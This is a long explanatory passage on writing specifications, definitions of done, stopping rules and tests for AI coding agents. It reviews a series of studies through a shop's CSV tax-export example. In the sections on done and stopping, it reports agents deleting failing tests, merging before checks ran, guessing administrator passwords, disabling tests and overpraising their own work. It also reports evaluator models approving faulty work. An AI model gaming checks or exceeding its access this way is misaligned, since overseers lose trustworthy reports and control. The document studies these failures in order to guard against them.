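| 3 (boundary) | Ana ordered one item at 23:59 on 31 December 2025 and another a minute later, New York time | The file has a row for the first item only | Dating orders by UTC, which puts both in 2026 |
| 4 (failure) | The database fails after returning three of Ana's six items | Ana sees an error message and gets no file | A half-finished file that looks complete |
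| 5 (exclusion) | Ana cancelled one of her two three-item orders | The file has a header and three rows | Cancelled purchases in a tax return |

The owner can read these scenarios and object to them without knowing how to program. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the speaker finds AI-written tests even harder to read than AI-written code and puts such scenarios between the specification and the tests. The scenarios still need code that connects each sentence to the program. If an agent writes this code, it may make mistakes.

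The templates don't make a requirement precise by themselves. *Feature Specs*, a documentation page for Amazon Web Services' coding tool Kiro, claims that requirements in EARS form are unambiguous and translate directly into test cases. But "When a user requests an export, the system shall return the user's orders as CSV" fits the template and still leaves open nearly everything the original sentence did. The precision in the five lines came from the owner's answers. EARS helps mainly by prompting writers to consider conditions they might skip, such as what happens when the database fails.

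Some vague qualities become testable once somebody adds a number and a condition. For "fast", Claudino and colleagues quote a project that promises results within 5 seconds for networks of up to 500 devices. "Easy to use" is harder to test. The owner could require that nine out of ten customers in a trial download the right file within a minute and without help, but this needs ten customers, so nobody will repeat it after each change to the code. A simpler substitute, such as "no more than three clicks", is easy to automate, but an agent could satisfy it with a button that users don't recognise. The owner probably has to keep a human check for ease of use and say so in the specification.

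### Spec-driven development

Spec-driven development means writing a specification before an agent writes code and using it to direct the work. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* introduces Spec Kit, a free toolkit for using this practice with existing coding agents. Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* describes a similar sequence of stages.

| Stage | GitHub Spec Kit | Kiro | What the person reviews |
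|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | The agent expands a description of what to build and why into a detailed specification | A requirements file with user stories and EARS criteria | Missing scenarios and edge cases |
| Plan | The person supplies the technology and constraints, and the agent writes a technical plan | A design file with components, data models and a testing strategy | Whether the design is feasible and meets the requirements |
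| Split into tasks | Small pieces of work that an agent can build and test separately | A task file with expected outcomes and dependencies | The breakdown and its priorities |
| Implement | The agent works through the tasks one by one or in parallel | The person starts tasks singly or all together | Small changes to the code |

For the export, the tasks might be to work out an order's year in New York time, turn an item into a row, and add the download button. A time zone mistake would then show up in a change of a few lines.

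In both tools the agent writes most of the specification and the person corrects it. The agent still guesses, but the person can read its guesses before they become code. An owner who reads "the file contains one row per order" can object at once. This only works if somebody reads the document. Kiro's Quick Spec mode asks its clarifying questions at the start and then runs all three planning phases without stopping for approval. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a separate planning phase didn't raise success.

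Software can do some of the reviewing. Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* describes a check of the whole set of requirements for contradictions, ambiguities and gaps. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that language models first rewrite the requirements as testable criteria and translate them into formal logic. A solver, a program that analyzes logical conditions, then checks the result. It could detect that "include every order from the year" conflicts with "leave out cancelled orders". It cannot determine which of the two the owner wants, and a consistent set of wrong requirements would pass.

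The name "spec-driven development" covers quite different practices. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) tried three tools and distinguished three levels. In *spec-first* work, a team writes a specification for one task and may then discard it. In *spec-anchored* work, the team keeps the specification and updates it whenever the feature changes. In *spec-as-source* work, people edit only the specification, never the code. She judged Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit to be spec-first, although GitHub describes specifications as living documents. Only the third tool, from Tessl, aimed beyond spec-first, and it marked its generated code with a warning not to edit it. Böckeler had also heard people use "spec" to mean little more than a detailed prompt.

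Böckeler used the tools in September 2025 and warned that they were changing fast, so her classification of each may be out of date. The distinction still matters because a result about one of these practices may not hold for the others. For example, a team that discards its specifications can't have problems with outdated ones, while a team that generates all its code from specifications needs the code to behave the same way each time it is generated. Böckeler got different results when she repeatedly generated code from one Tessl specification.

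### Do better specifications go with better software?

Claudino and colleagues made the largest attempt so far to relate the quality of these documents to the resulting software. They searched GitHub in April 2026 and kept 114 public projects whose specifications were meant to guide an agent. Two researchers scored the projects from 0 to 3 on each of ten qualities, seven of them from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, for a maximum total of 30. Both researchers scored the same 36 projects and gave identical ratings about four times out of five, which is decent agreement for judgments of this kind. They then divided the remaining projects.

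The researchers derived 40 practices from the highest-scoring projects, such as marking unresolved decisions, stating exclusions and naming a command that checks a target. They showed these to 15 practitioners, and a majority agreed with each one. Fourteen agreed with using consistent wording such as "must", and 14 agreed with describing exceptional behaviour. Four disagreed with tracing every requirement to the code that implements it, and one of them doubted that anyone would read everything agents produce. These ratings are opinions. The researchers recruited participants through their professional network and referrals, and the participants judged the practices from cards without trying the framework in their own projects.

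The comparison with code is more interesting. Claudino and colleagues split the projects into three bands by specification score. The figures below are medians.

| Measure | Bottom band (18 or less) | Middle band (19–22) | Top band (23 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 161.7 | 137.2 |
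| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

The top band looks better on most measures, but its bug density is about the same as the bottom band's. The middle band does no better than the bottom on complexity or bug fixes, and it has more vulnerabilities. Across all projects the relationship is weak. The strongest rank correlation, between the specification score and the share of bug-fix commits, is −0.21, so the score accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in rank.

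None of these measures shows whether the software did what its users wanted. SonarQube, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, supplied the bug and vulnerability counts. An export with one row per order could pass such a scan without a warning. Claudino and colleagues identified bug fixes by the first words of the commit message, so how a team writes its messages affects its score.

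The last row of the table suggests another explanation for the results in the other rows. A project with a dozen contributors probably has more reviewers, more experience and more reason to write things down, and any of these could produce both better documents and simpler code. Claudino and colleagues did not adjust statistically for such differences. They say that the associations can't establish causation, and that contributors may affect specifications rather than the reverse.

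*Specification Format Effects When the Developer Changes from Human to AI* (Ogunseye, 2026) is a smaller study of the link between a specification and its immediate result. Ten teams, with 50 undergraduates in total, built applications on Base44, a platform that generates software from descriptions. Every team started with plain text, then rebuilt its application from either user stories with acceptance criteria or visual models. Specification quality correlated strongly with success on the first attempt (rank correlation 0.70). User stories did better than visual models by about half a standard deviation, and the remaining errors were more often in the layout than in the logic.

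Ten teams is a very small sample. If the correlation uses one value per team, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the relationship could be negligible or nearly perfect. A difference of half a standard deviation between two groups of about five teams could easily be due to chance. Plain text always came first, so any improvement over it may come from practice, since teams built the same application twice. Ogunseye also found that students who could explain what makes a good specification didn't write one, which seems quite believable and doesn't depend on statistics.

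Neither study varied the quality of a specification while keeping the team and the task the same. In the classroom, the stronger teams may have written better descriptions, chosen more manageable applications and used the platform more skilfully. Li and colleagues' experiments, which gave the same model more or less information, are better evidence that missing requirements cause failures. But they didn't test a spec-driven process, and an agent can be given complete information without one.

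InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) reports its author's experiments on that process. On small single-function tasks, models succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote code directly and 92% when they wrote a specification first. Telling them to think about edge cases first, with no specification, gave 95%, so the benefit on easy tasks seems to come from the extra thinking. On a banking service with twenty rules, a weak model went from 23.8% to 45% when it wrote a specification and then implemented it in a separate step. A strong model, which had little room to improve, gained about two points. The banking result rests on very few runs and isn't statistically significant, and the separate step also gave the model a second pass at the problem. On this evidence, the process is most likely to help when a task has many rules and the model struggles with them.

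### Testing the specification itself

The owner can look for gaps in a specification before relying on it. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) suggests giving the specification to two engineers, or two independent language models, and comparing what their programs visibly do. If one program's export has a row per order and the other's has a row per item, the specification allows both, and the owner has to choose. Böckeler did something similar with Tessl, making a specification more and more specific until the generated code varied less.

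The 90% figure used for the seven open choices gives an idea of how much this would find. Suppose a choice has two readings and each implementer independently picks the more common one 90% of the time. They differ with probability

$$1 - (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.18$$

With seven such choices, the chance of at least one difference is $1 - 0.82^7$, or about 75%. The test would usually show that the specification is loose, but on average it would expose only one or two of the seven gaps. With five implementers, each gap would have about a 41% chance of being exposed.

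Real implementers are less independent than this, especially if both are copies of the same model. A difference between their programs also shows up only on data that triggers it. Two exports that treat cancelled orders differently produce identical files for a customer who never cancelled anything. When the programs agree, the owner learns only that both implementers understood the text the same way, which may not be what the owner meant.

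Monperrus's own experiment doesn't settle how well the test works. He had an agent build a new coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then built another from the same text. He checked both by hand and found that they met the specification. This shows that the text was sufficient twice, for a small program of a kind familiar to any recent model, but not that it would expose a disagreement between independent readers.

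Another approach is to generate both code and tests from the specification and run the tests on the code. *WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026) describes an agent that gathers relevant code from the project, organizes the task into structured requirements, and generates a program and tests from them. If the program fails any test, the agent treats the requirements as possibly deficient. It classifies the problem as a conflict, an omission or an ambiguity, revises the requirements and tries again, keeping the version with the best score.

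Tian took 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks and graded the final code with the benchmarks' own tests. On SWE-bench Pro, with the model DeepSeek-V3.2, WiseSpec solved 35% of the tasks and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 24%. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, WiseSpec solved 56% and Claude Code 53%, a difference too small to mean much if the sample was again 100 tasks. WiseSpec seems to help weaker models, but Tian doesn't separate the effect of better requirements from the effects of collecting more context and making several attempts.

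This method is a circular test of the specification when the code and the tests are based on the same misreading. Suppose the structured requirements call for "one row per order" because the model that wrote them misread the owner's sentence. The program writes one row per order, the tests check for that, and everything passes. WiseSpec would give these requirements a perfect score, but the accountants would still have no tax rates. In terms of the three sets, $C$ matches $S$, but nobody has compared $S$ with $U$.

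A failed run can still be useful because it may show that the model read the text one way for the code and another way for the tests, although the model may also just have written a faulty program. To avoid circular testing, at least some expected results must come from outside the generated requirements. The count of six rows in Ana's file qualifies if the owner wrote or confirmed it.

### Review burden, length and drift

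Böckeler's main complaint about the tools was how much she had to read. She asked Kiro to fix a small bug, and it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit generated so many repetitive files for a medium-sized feature that she would rather have reviewed code. She never finished that feature, and thought she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time the documents took.

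The makers reply that a person then reviews small changes rather than thousands of lines at once, and catches a mistake before it reaches the code. Kiro now sends bug fixes through a separate workflow. Neither answer shows that reading the specification saves time overall, and the only available measurement suggests that it adds time. In a study that InfoQ describes, five reviewers searched AI-written banking services for departures from the intended behaviour, once with an approved specification and once without.

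Reviewers who had the specification could name the violated requirement for 81% of their findings, while the figure for those without it was necessarily zero because they had no requirements to cite. Being able to cite a requirement is still useful, because reviewers who saw only the code repeatedly wrote that they couldn't tell whether a behaviour was intended. In the export, a reviewer who notices that cancelled orders are missing needs line 5 to know whether that is a defect. Five reviewers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the trade-off is plausible. It favours detailed specifications for work like payments and tax records, and a sentence or two for a change that the owner can judge by looking at it.

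Long documents also seem to be harder for agents to follow. In Böckeler's trial, Spec Kit's research notes described existing classes, and the agent mistook the descriptions for new requirements and wrote the classes again. At other times it followed a general rule far too eagerly. Monperrus recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading, though this is a rule of thumb and not a measured threshold. He also cites a project with a specification of about 34,900 words as evidence that longer ones can work.

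The usual answer is to split the work into tasks so that the agent needs only part of the document at a time. The right amount of specification also depends on who reads it. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* argues that one agent on a small task can often recover from loose instructions because a person notices when it goes wrong. When several agents build on each other's output, each takes the previous one's misreading as fact, so they need firmer rules about data formats and failures. The five lines for the export are well within any of these limits.

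Drift is a slower problem in which the specification and the code come to describe different behaviour, usually because somebody changed only one of them. Eisele's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* describes projects where, after six months, the requirements, designs and task lists have become a second system that is weeks behind the code.

Piskala proposes deriving tests from the specification so that they fail when the code diverges from it. *Why Passing Tests Can Miss a Changed Requirement* (Eisele, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In a shopping-cart example, Eisele changed a policy in the design from 30 to 90 days, but the code and the tests still used 30, so every test passed. Every requirement was also still linked to its tests, but the links recorded only which test belonged to which requirement, not whether the test still checked the right number of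 days.

Tessl's *Spec verification* recommends updating the specification and the code in the same change, and rejecting a change if a link points to a missing file. The automatic link check wouldn't have caught Eisele's case, because no file was missing. A reviewer might have caught it by comparing the 90 in the design with the 30 in the test.

A simple precaution is to change the test along with the requirement and run it before changing the code. A test for 90 days should fail on a program that still uses 30. If every test passes after a requirement changes, either the code already met the new requirement or no test covers the difference. If the owner later decides that cancelled orders should appear in the export with a mark, somebody has to rewrite the scenario for line 5, because the old one will keep passing as long as the export leaves those orders out.

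Eisele's remedy is to write a small brief for each change and keep lasting rules in the project's ordinary engineering files, instead of maintaining a large collection of documents. This leaves less text to fall out of date. For the export, the owner could discard the plan and task list after delivery and keep the five lines and their scenarios.

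## Definitions of done and when an agent may stop

The export now has five requirements, each with a scenario that can test it. An agent's run to build it has to end at some point.

A coding agent works in a loop. The model proposes a command, and a surrounding program called the harness runs it and returns the output. The run usually ends when the model submits its work, but it can also end because it reaches a limit on steps or cost, or because a person or a rule in the harness stops it. If the harness doesn't check the work when the model submits it, the submission shows only that the model has stopped.

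An agent can make two errors when deciding whether to stop. It can declare a feature finished too early, for instance while the export still includes cancelled orders, or it can keep working on a finished feature, which costs money and can break working code. A rule that makes an agent stop sooner reduces the second error but usually increases the first, unless it distinguishes finished from unfinished work. For the shop owner, stopping too early is probably worse, since a few needless test runs cost less than a wrong tax return.

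### Agreeing beforehand on what counts as finished

An agent is more likely to stop before the work is done when the project is long. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, so a project of many hours may need several sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the last. An agent that opens a half-built application may see working pages and conclude that the job is complete.

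Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) addresses this with a written list. In the first session, an initializing agent turns the user's request into a file listing the features, a progress log and a script that starts the application. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* reports that the list for a copy of the chat site claude.ai had over 200 features, all initially marked as failing. Later sessions use a coding agent, the same system with a different opening prompt. It reads the log, picks one feature, builds it, tests it in a browser, marks it as passing and saves its work for the next session.

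In this format, the fifth line of the export's specification could become:

```
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "Export leaves out cancelled orders",
  "steps": [
    "Cancel one of Ana's two three-item orders from 2025",
    "Sign in as Ana and export 2025",
    "Check that the file has a header and three rows"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

According to Seven Mental, a set of notes on the design, the coding agent may change only the last field and may not delete or reword a test. These limits are only instructions unless the harness enforces them.

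If an agent declares the project complete while forty entries are still marked "false", the list shows that it stopped too early. But the agent that builds a feature also decides when to mark it as passing. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of the design, reports that agents often marked features as passing after testing individual functions, even though the interface was broken. The design therefore calls for a browser test. Even so, Anthropic later wrote that applications from its earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had real bugs when someone tried to use them.

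Anthropic's second design, published in 2026, gives the marking to a different agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) identifies the engineer behind it as Prithvi Rajasekaran. He had found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, so he divided the job among three agents:

1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out most technical detail, because a mistake there would spread to everything built later.
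2. Before each stage of the work, a generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. An evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. Anthropic calls the result a "sprint contract".
3. The generator builds that stage.
4. The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would. If any score falls below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the generator gets a list of what went wrong.

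Rajasekaran tried this on a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. One contract, for the level editor, had 27 criteria. He also gave the same request to a single agent, whose program looked fine at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to input. The three agents produced a game he could play, although he got stuck at a wall he couldn't jump over. Their run cost over 20 times as much as the single agent's.

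This is thin evidence that the contracts helped. It comes from one request, which the planner had expanded to 16 features, so part of the extra money went toward a larger program. Anthropic also designed the harness, sells the model inside it and judged the results itself. Anthropic is fairly open about the failures, though. In early runs the evaluator found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Rajasekaran had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before he found its grading reasonable.

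When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out, he removed the stages and had the evaluator check the finished application instead. Building a music production program this way took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record, defects that a screenshot might not have shown. He concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task goes beyond what the model does reliably by itself.

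Neither version has the user approve what counts as done. If the generator and the evaluator misread the request in the same way, their checks are as circular as WiseSpec's.

### A definition of done for the export

The entries in Anthropic's feature lists are acceptance criteria. A single item in a definition of done can include the export's criteria, so the shop's list might need only six items.

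| Item | For the export | Who decides | Could the agent change the item or its test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every acceptance scenario passes | The five scenarios about Ana's file | A command | Yes, if it can edit the scenarios or the code that runs them |
| All earlier tests still exist and pass | The shop's tests from before the change | A command that also compares the old and new lists of tests | It can delete or weaken a test, and the comparison reveals only the deletion |
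| The checks ran on the version that goes live | Results for the exact code that customers will use | The server that stores the code | Yes, if it can change the server's rules |
| The feature works in the running shop | Sign in as Ana, download 2025 and open the file | A second model with a browser | It can't edit the instructions if they are stored elsewhere, but it can mislead the model with a false work report |
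| Someone has read the change | No customer can reach another customer's orders | A programmer | No |
| The person who asked accepts the result | One real customer's file matches the orders page and has what an accountant needs | The owner | No |

Agents sometimes interfere with tests. The blog post *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026) describes an agent that saw deletion as a way to get rid of failing tests. Its author thought that blocking all edits to test files would do more harm than good, since an agent often has legitimate reasons to change them. Instead, he added to the agent's standing instructions that only a reduction in test coverage is worse than a failing test. The problem never came back, though this is only one person's experience. A stricter arrangement would let the agent edit its working copy of the test scenarios, while the command that decides whether the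 work is done runs the owner's copy, which the agent can't write to.

*Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) shows why the third item matters. An agent wrote the tests Meiklejohn had asked for and set up a server to run them on each change, but then merged its changes into the main version before any check had started. The server blocked merges only when a check failed, so it let this one through. Meiklejohn also found that none of his 154 tests covered the application's core flow, so making the agent wait for them would have prevented only part of the problem.

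The agent can stop once the first four items hold. The feature is finished only when the programmer and the owner have also accepted it, which may be days later. If the owner's list is in a file the agent can edit, someone should check that the agent hasn't shortened it.

### Working on after the tests pass

The first two items suggest a simple rule of ending the run as soon as the tests pass. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) estimated what this rule would save and how much quality would be lost. They used about 6,000 runs in which eight open models had worked on issues from SWE-bench Verified. They recovered the patch, meaning all changes to the code so far, at each step by replaying the recorded commands or saving the agent's changes as it worked. They then ran hidden tests on the intermediate patches to determine when a patch had become correct and what the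 agent would have delivered if it had stopped earlier.

The project's tests passed during 60% of the runs by the study's main model, Qwen3.6-27B, in a harness called mini-SWE-agent. In those runs, the model ran 18 more commands after the tests first passed, which accounted for 42% of the runs' cost. In 80% to 87% of those runs, it then submitted the patch it already had at the first pass.

Yang and colleagues also asked the agent, at the first passing test in each of 439 cases, whether it would submit now. It agreed in only 6% to 7% of them, partly because it mostly ignored the question and issued its next testing command. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it went on, the patch already passed the hidden tests. A fresh copy of the model, shown only the issue, the patch and the test result, also unnecessarily called for more work on 160 of 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests.

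Some caution was justified, because hidden tests failed in about 30% of runs where the agent's own test had passed. But in mini-SWE-agent the extra work rarely corrected these failures. Between 25% and 34% of the runs with a passing self-test had a faulty patch at that point, and only 2% to 6% went on to produce a correct one. An agent that already treats its patch as correct may keep repeating tests that can't reveal the fault.

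The most promising rule waits until the tests have passed twice on the same patch. On 386 new runs it reduced cost by 22.8% and solved 1.0 percentage point fewer tasks. Yang and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to two points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a bigger one. They break the effect of a stopping rule into three factors:

$$\Delta Q = -r \cdot u \cdot \delta$$

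Here $\Delta Q$ is the change in the share of tasks solved, $r$ is the share of runs that the rule stops, and $u$ is the share of those in which the agent would have changed the patch later. The last factor, $\delta$, is the net repair per change: how often later changes turn a failing patch into a passing one, minus how often they do the reverse. In a second harness, SWE-agent, the rule stopped 88% of runs, the agent would have changed its patch in 40% of those, and the net repair was 0.08. The loss is therefore

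$$0.88 \times 0.40 \times 0.08 \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent the net repair was about the same, but the agent changed its patch after only 10% of stops, and the loss was 0.3 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash $\delta$ was negative, because its later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping it earlier raised its success rate. A team therefore has to measure its own agent before choosing a rule, and measuring $\delta$ takes hidden tests.

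The rule doesn't carry over directly to new features, because the agents in these experiments were fixing issues in projects that already had test suites. The shop's existing tests don't cover the export and would probably pass twice after a trivial edit, so the rule has to count passes of the five scenarios instead. The experiments also used open models, with extended reasoning switched off where possible, so the strongest commercial agents may do a different amount of needless work.

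### Requests without a finish line

Some requests don't define when the work is finished. An agent told to "clean this up" can always refactor the code further, restructuring it without changing what it does. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 small Java programs that left little room for improvement. A simulated user asked for further refactoring ten times in a row and never said what to change or why. The agent left the code alone in only 454 of the 3,000 turns.

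Most of the improvement in standard quality measures came in the first turn, and after that the agents mainly added code. On the smallest programs, the models changed between 8 and 31 times the original number of lines before they first left the code unchanged. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on these programs, after about three turns on average, but resumed editing when the user kept asking.

Jiang and colleagues call this over-compliance, and describe their user as deliberately demanding. Most people don't make the same request ten times, and when someone does, another edit is not an absurd response. The finding that agents edit code while saying that no edit is needed is also less reliable than it looks. Opus 4.8 reportedly did so in 71.7% of the turns with such a statement on the larger programs. A keyword search identified the statements, and it would presumably match a remark that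 one method needs no changes while the agent edits another. Jiang and colleagues counted matches in turns with an edit, 28% of the total, as false alarms when they measured the search's accuracy, but as evidence against the agents when they measured self-contradiction.

If nobody says what would be enough, repeated requests tend to produce more code. This basic result doesn't depend on the keyword search. In 275 of the turns without an edit, the agent asked for a concrete goal. The user could supply one at the start, such as "no function longer than 40 lines, and all tests still pass".

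### Tasks that the agent can't finish

An agent may also have to stop because it is blocked. If its database account isn't allowed to read the orders table, for example, it can write the export but can't test it, and only the owner can grant access. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, created obstacles of this kind in 102 repair tasks and recorded 19,371 runs by eight models. In one task, the source folder is read-only and belongs to the system administrator, so the agent can't save a fix.

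For each obstacle, Chen and colleagues defined the evidence that should convince an agent that it needs help. When outside help was necessary, agents collected this evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then issued about 39 more commands, and 34.0% of runs continued until they hit a limit, usually the budget of 80 steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled tests, and every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

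Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share of runs that hit the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. Even without the tool, agents could stop by submitting their work marked as unverified. Kimi K2.5 hit the limit in over 70% of runs without the tool, while the two GPT-5.6 models never did. The tool also led some agents to give up too early. In ten runs, an agent handed over an empty patch although the fault would have cleared after another try. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

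The owner's definition of done could therefore also allow the agent to end a run when it is blocked, provided it reports the obstacle, what it has tried and what it needs. The export would still remain listed as unfinished.

### Building on unchecked work

Stopping too early does more harm when later features depend on the unfinished one. After the export, the owner might ask for a monthly e-mail that attaches the file, and then a page that totals the tax in it. If the export puts New Year's Eve orders in the wrong year, both later features will be wrong too.

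Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten agents on 280 such sequences, each with 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. Language models wrote each request from tests that the project's developers had added. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had submitted for the previous request. After each submission, hidden tests checked all requests so far, but the agent never saw the results. A sequence counted as complete if the final code passed every hidden test.

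On average the agents completed 51% of chains, compared with 95% of requests taken one at a time. This contrast overstates how far errors accumulate. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each request right, it gets all twenty right with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The agents completed 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test along the way. Twenty chances to fail are enough to explain that figure, even if no mistake causes another. The 51% figure is higher because agents sometimes repaired earlier damage before the end of the chain.

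Better evidence comes from sorting requests by how many earlier ones were still failing when the agent began. The results are averages over the ten models.

| Earlier requests still failing | Next request succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| One | 88.3% |
| Two | 82.4% |
| Three or more | 73.6% |

Part of this decline could arise because hard requests come in clusters, so that an early failure predicts a later one without causing it. To check, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' own code from that point in the history. The requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often there than on code with an undetected mistake, so one undetected mistake does make the next more likely. The agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed.

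Agents did worse because they were building on work that nobody had checked, not because an agent had written it. When their earlier code had passed its hidden tests, agents succeeded almost as often on it as on the developers' code, with a difference of less than four points for every model.

A second model was a poor substitute for those hidden tests. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. This is a reason for caution about the fourth item in the shop's definition of done, though these reviewers are only roughly comparable to Anthropic's evaluator, which checked a running application against agreed criteria after a person had tuned it against his own judgment.

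When the harness sent an agent the message "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. With these repairs, the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test also rose by 3 to 9 points. Naming the failing test worked better than repeating the bare message.

Cuadron and Gupta's chains differ somewhat from the owner's three features, since many of the projects are small and a request may not depend on the one before it. No person has reviewed the model-written requests, and all ten agents failed 16% of the chains on the first attempt, some perhaps because of a flaw in the text. Still, they advise trying out a feature before requesting another that relies on it, which for the export takes a few minutes with one customer's file. The owner can also object without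 being certain. In a trial with two of the models, wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points.

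## Turning a specification into tests

The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's repair experiment could learn from hidden tests that something was wrong. The shop owner has no such tests for the export, so someone, usually the agent, has to write tests from the export's five requirements.

### From one requirement to a test

Line 3 of the specification requires the export to assign each order to a year by New York time. A test of this line takes four steps:

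1. **Choose an input.** An order from June is useless because it falls in the same year in every time zone. The order from line 3's scenario, which Ana placed in New York at 23:59 on 31 December 2025, is better, because in UTC it was already 04:59 on 1 January.
2. **State what should happen.** The order belongs in the 2025 file.
3. **Run the export** for 2025.
4. **Judge the result.** If the order is missing, the test fails, and somebody has to work out whether the code, the test or line 3 is wrong.

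This is an example-based test, with one input and one expected result. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates the inputs. For any order $o$ that Ana didn't cancel and any year $y$, the rule is

$$o \in \text{file}(y) \iff \text{year}_{\text{New York}}(o) = y$$

The program can try thousands of orders, including some on dates that nobody thought of. But random orders can easily miss this mistake. The year in New York differs from the year in UTC for only five of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 100 orders at random times have about a 5.5% chance of including one that exposes it. The generator should place many of its orders close to midnight on New Year's Eve.

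The rule also has to match the specification. "Every order appears in exactly one year's file" is easier to write, but an export that uses UTC satisfies it too. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model wrote property-based tests from short requests, without the detailed rules. These tests caught 28 of 30 faulty programs, while tests with a few chosen edge cases caught 18. But two of the model's 15 sets of properties rejected a correct program because they required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII", which the specification allowed.

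### Coverage and mutation testing

Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests, measured in lines, branches or similar units. It can reveal code that no test has run, but a test can run a line without checking its result. Suppose the export gets the year with one line, `year = order.created_at.year`. A test with the June order runs that line, and so does a test that checks only whether the file is empty. Either test gives the line full coverage, even if it uses the wrong time zone.

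Mutation testing measures whether tests detect faults. A person or program plants a small fault in working code to produce a "mutant", then runs the tests. If a test fails, it has killed the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. For example, if a mutant of a correct export dates orders by UTC, the June test will pass, but the New Year's Eve test will fail and kill the mutant.

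In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had six models write whole test suites for 165 command-line programs from written specifications alone. The researchers planted an average of 74 faults in each program, each breaking one requirement. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of the faults and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, while the other four models each caught less than 40%. Yet about 95% of the top two models' tests were valid, meaning they passed on the original program.

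Many of the tests were correct but too weak. One planted fault made a search command ignore the second of two files, but GPT-5.6 Sol had tested the command with only one file. Opus wrote a test that requested a script for the Elvish command shell but checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands. The faulty program passed this test even though it returned a script for a different shell.

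These scores don't estimate how many everyday faults the tests would catch, because Egashira and colleagues favoured faults that are hard to trigger. 73% of the faults cause exactly one test to fail in the reference suite, which typically has several hundred. On the other hand, the models had unusually detailed specifications. On 30 of the programs, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it had only the developers' own documentation.

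Egashira and colleagues also discarded invalid tests by running them on the original program, which an owner can't do for a new feature. Opus's tests were valid 96.1% of the time. If errors were independent, there would be only about a 45% chance that all the tests in a set of 20 were valid.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined whether coverage and mutation scores predict how well tests detect real bugs, using over 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods. When the models had seen correct code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more real bugs (correlation 0.86, over 13 model settings), and the mutation score predicted this equally well. When the models had seen buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to whether their tests exposed the bug. Mutation testing doesn't apply in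 that case, because it uses only tests that pass, which excludes any test that has found the bug. A new export is closer to the buggy-code case, since nobody knows yet whether its code is right.

### SpecGuardBench

A good check must reject incorrect programs and accept every correct one, including those that differ from the program its author had in mind. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on 291 tasks from 13 open-source Python repositories.

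Each task concerns one requirement that Claude Opus 5 split off from the description of a larger feature. Opus then wrote an implementation that breaks that requirement but passes the feature's original tests. GPT-5.6-sol judged whether the violation was genuine and whether the code still met the feature's other requirements. About half of the requirements are postconditions, which are rules about what a function returns.

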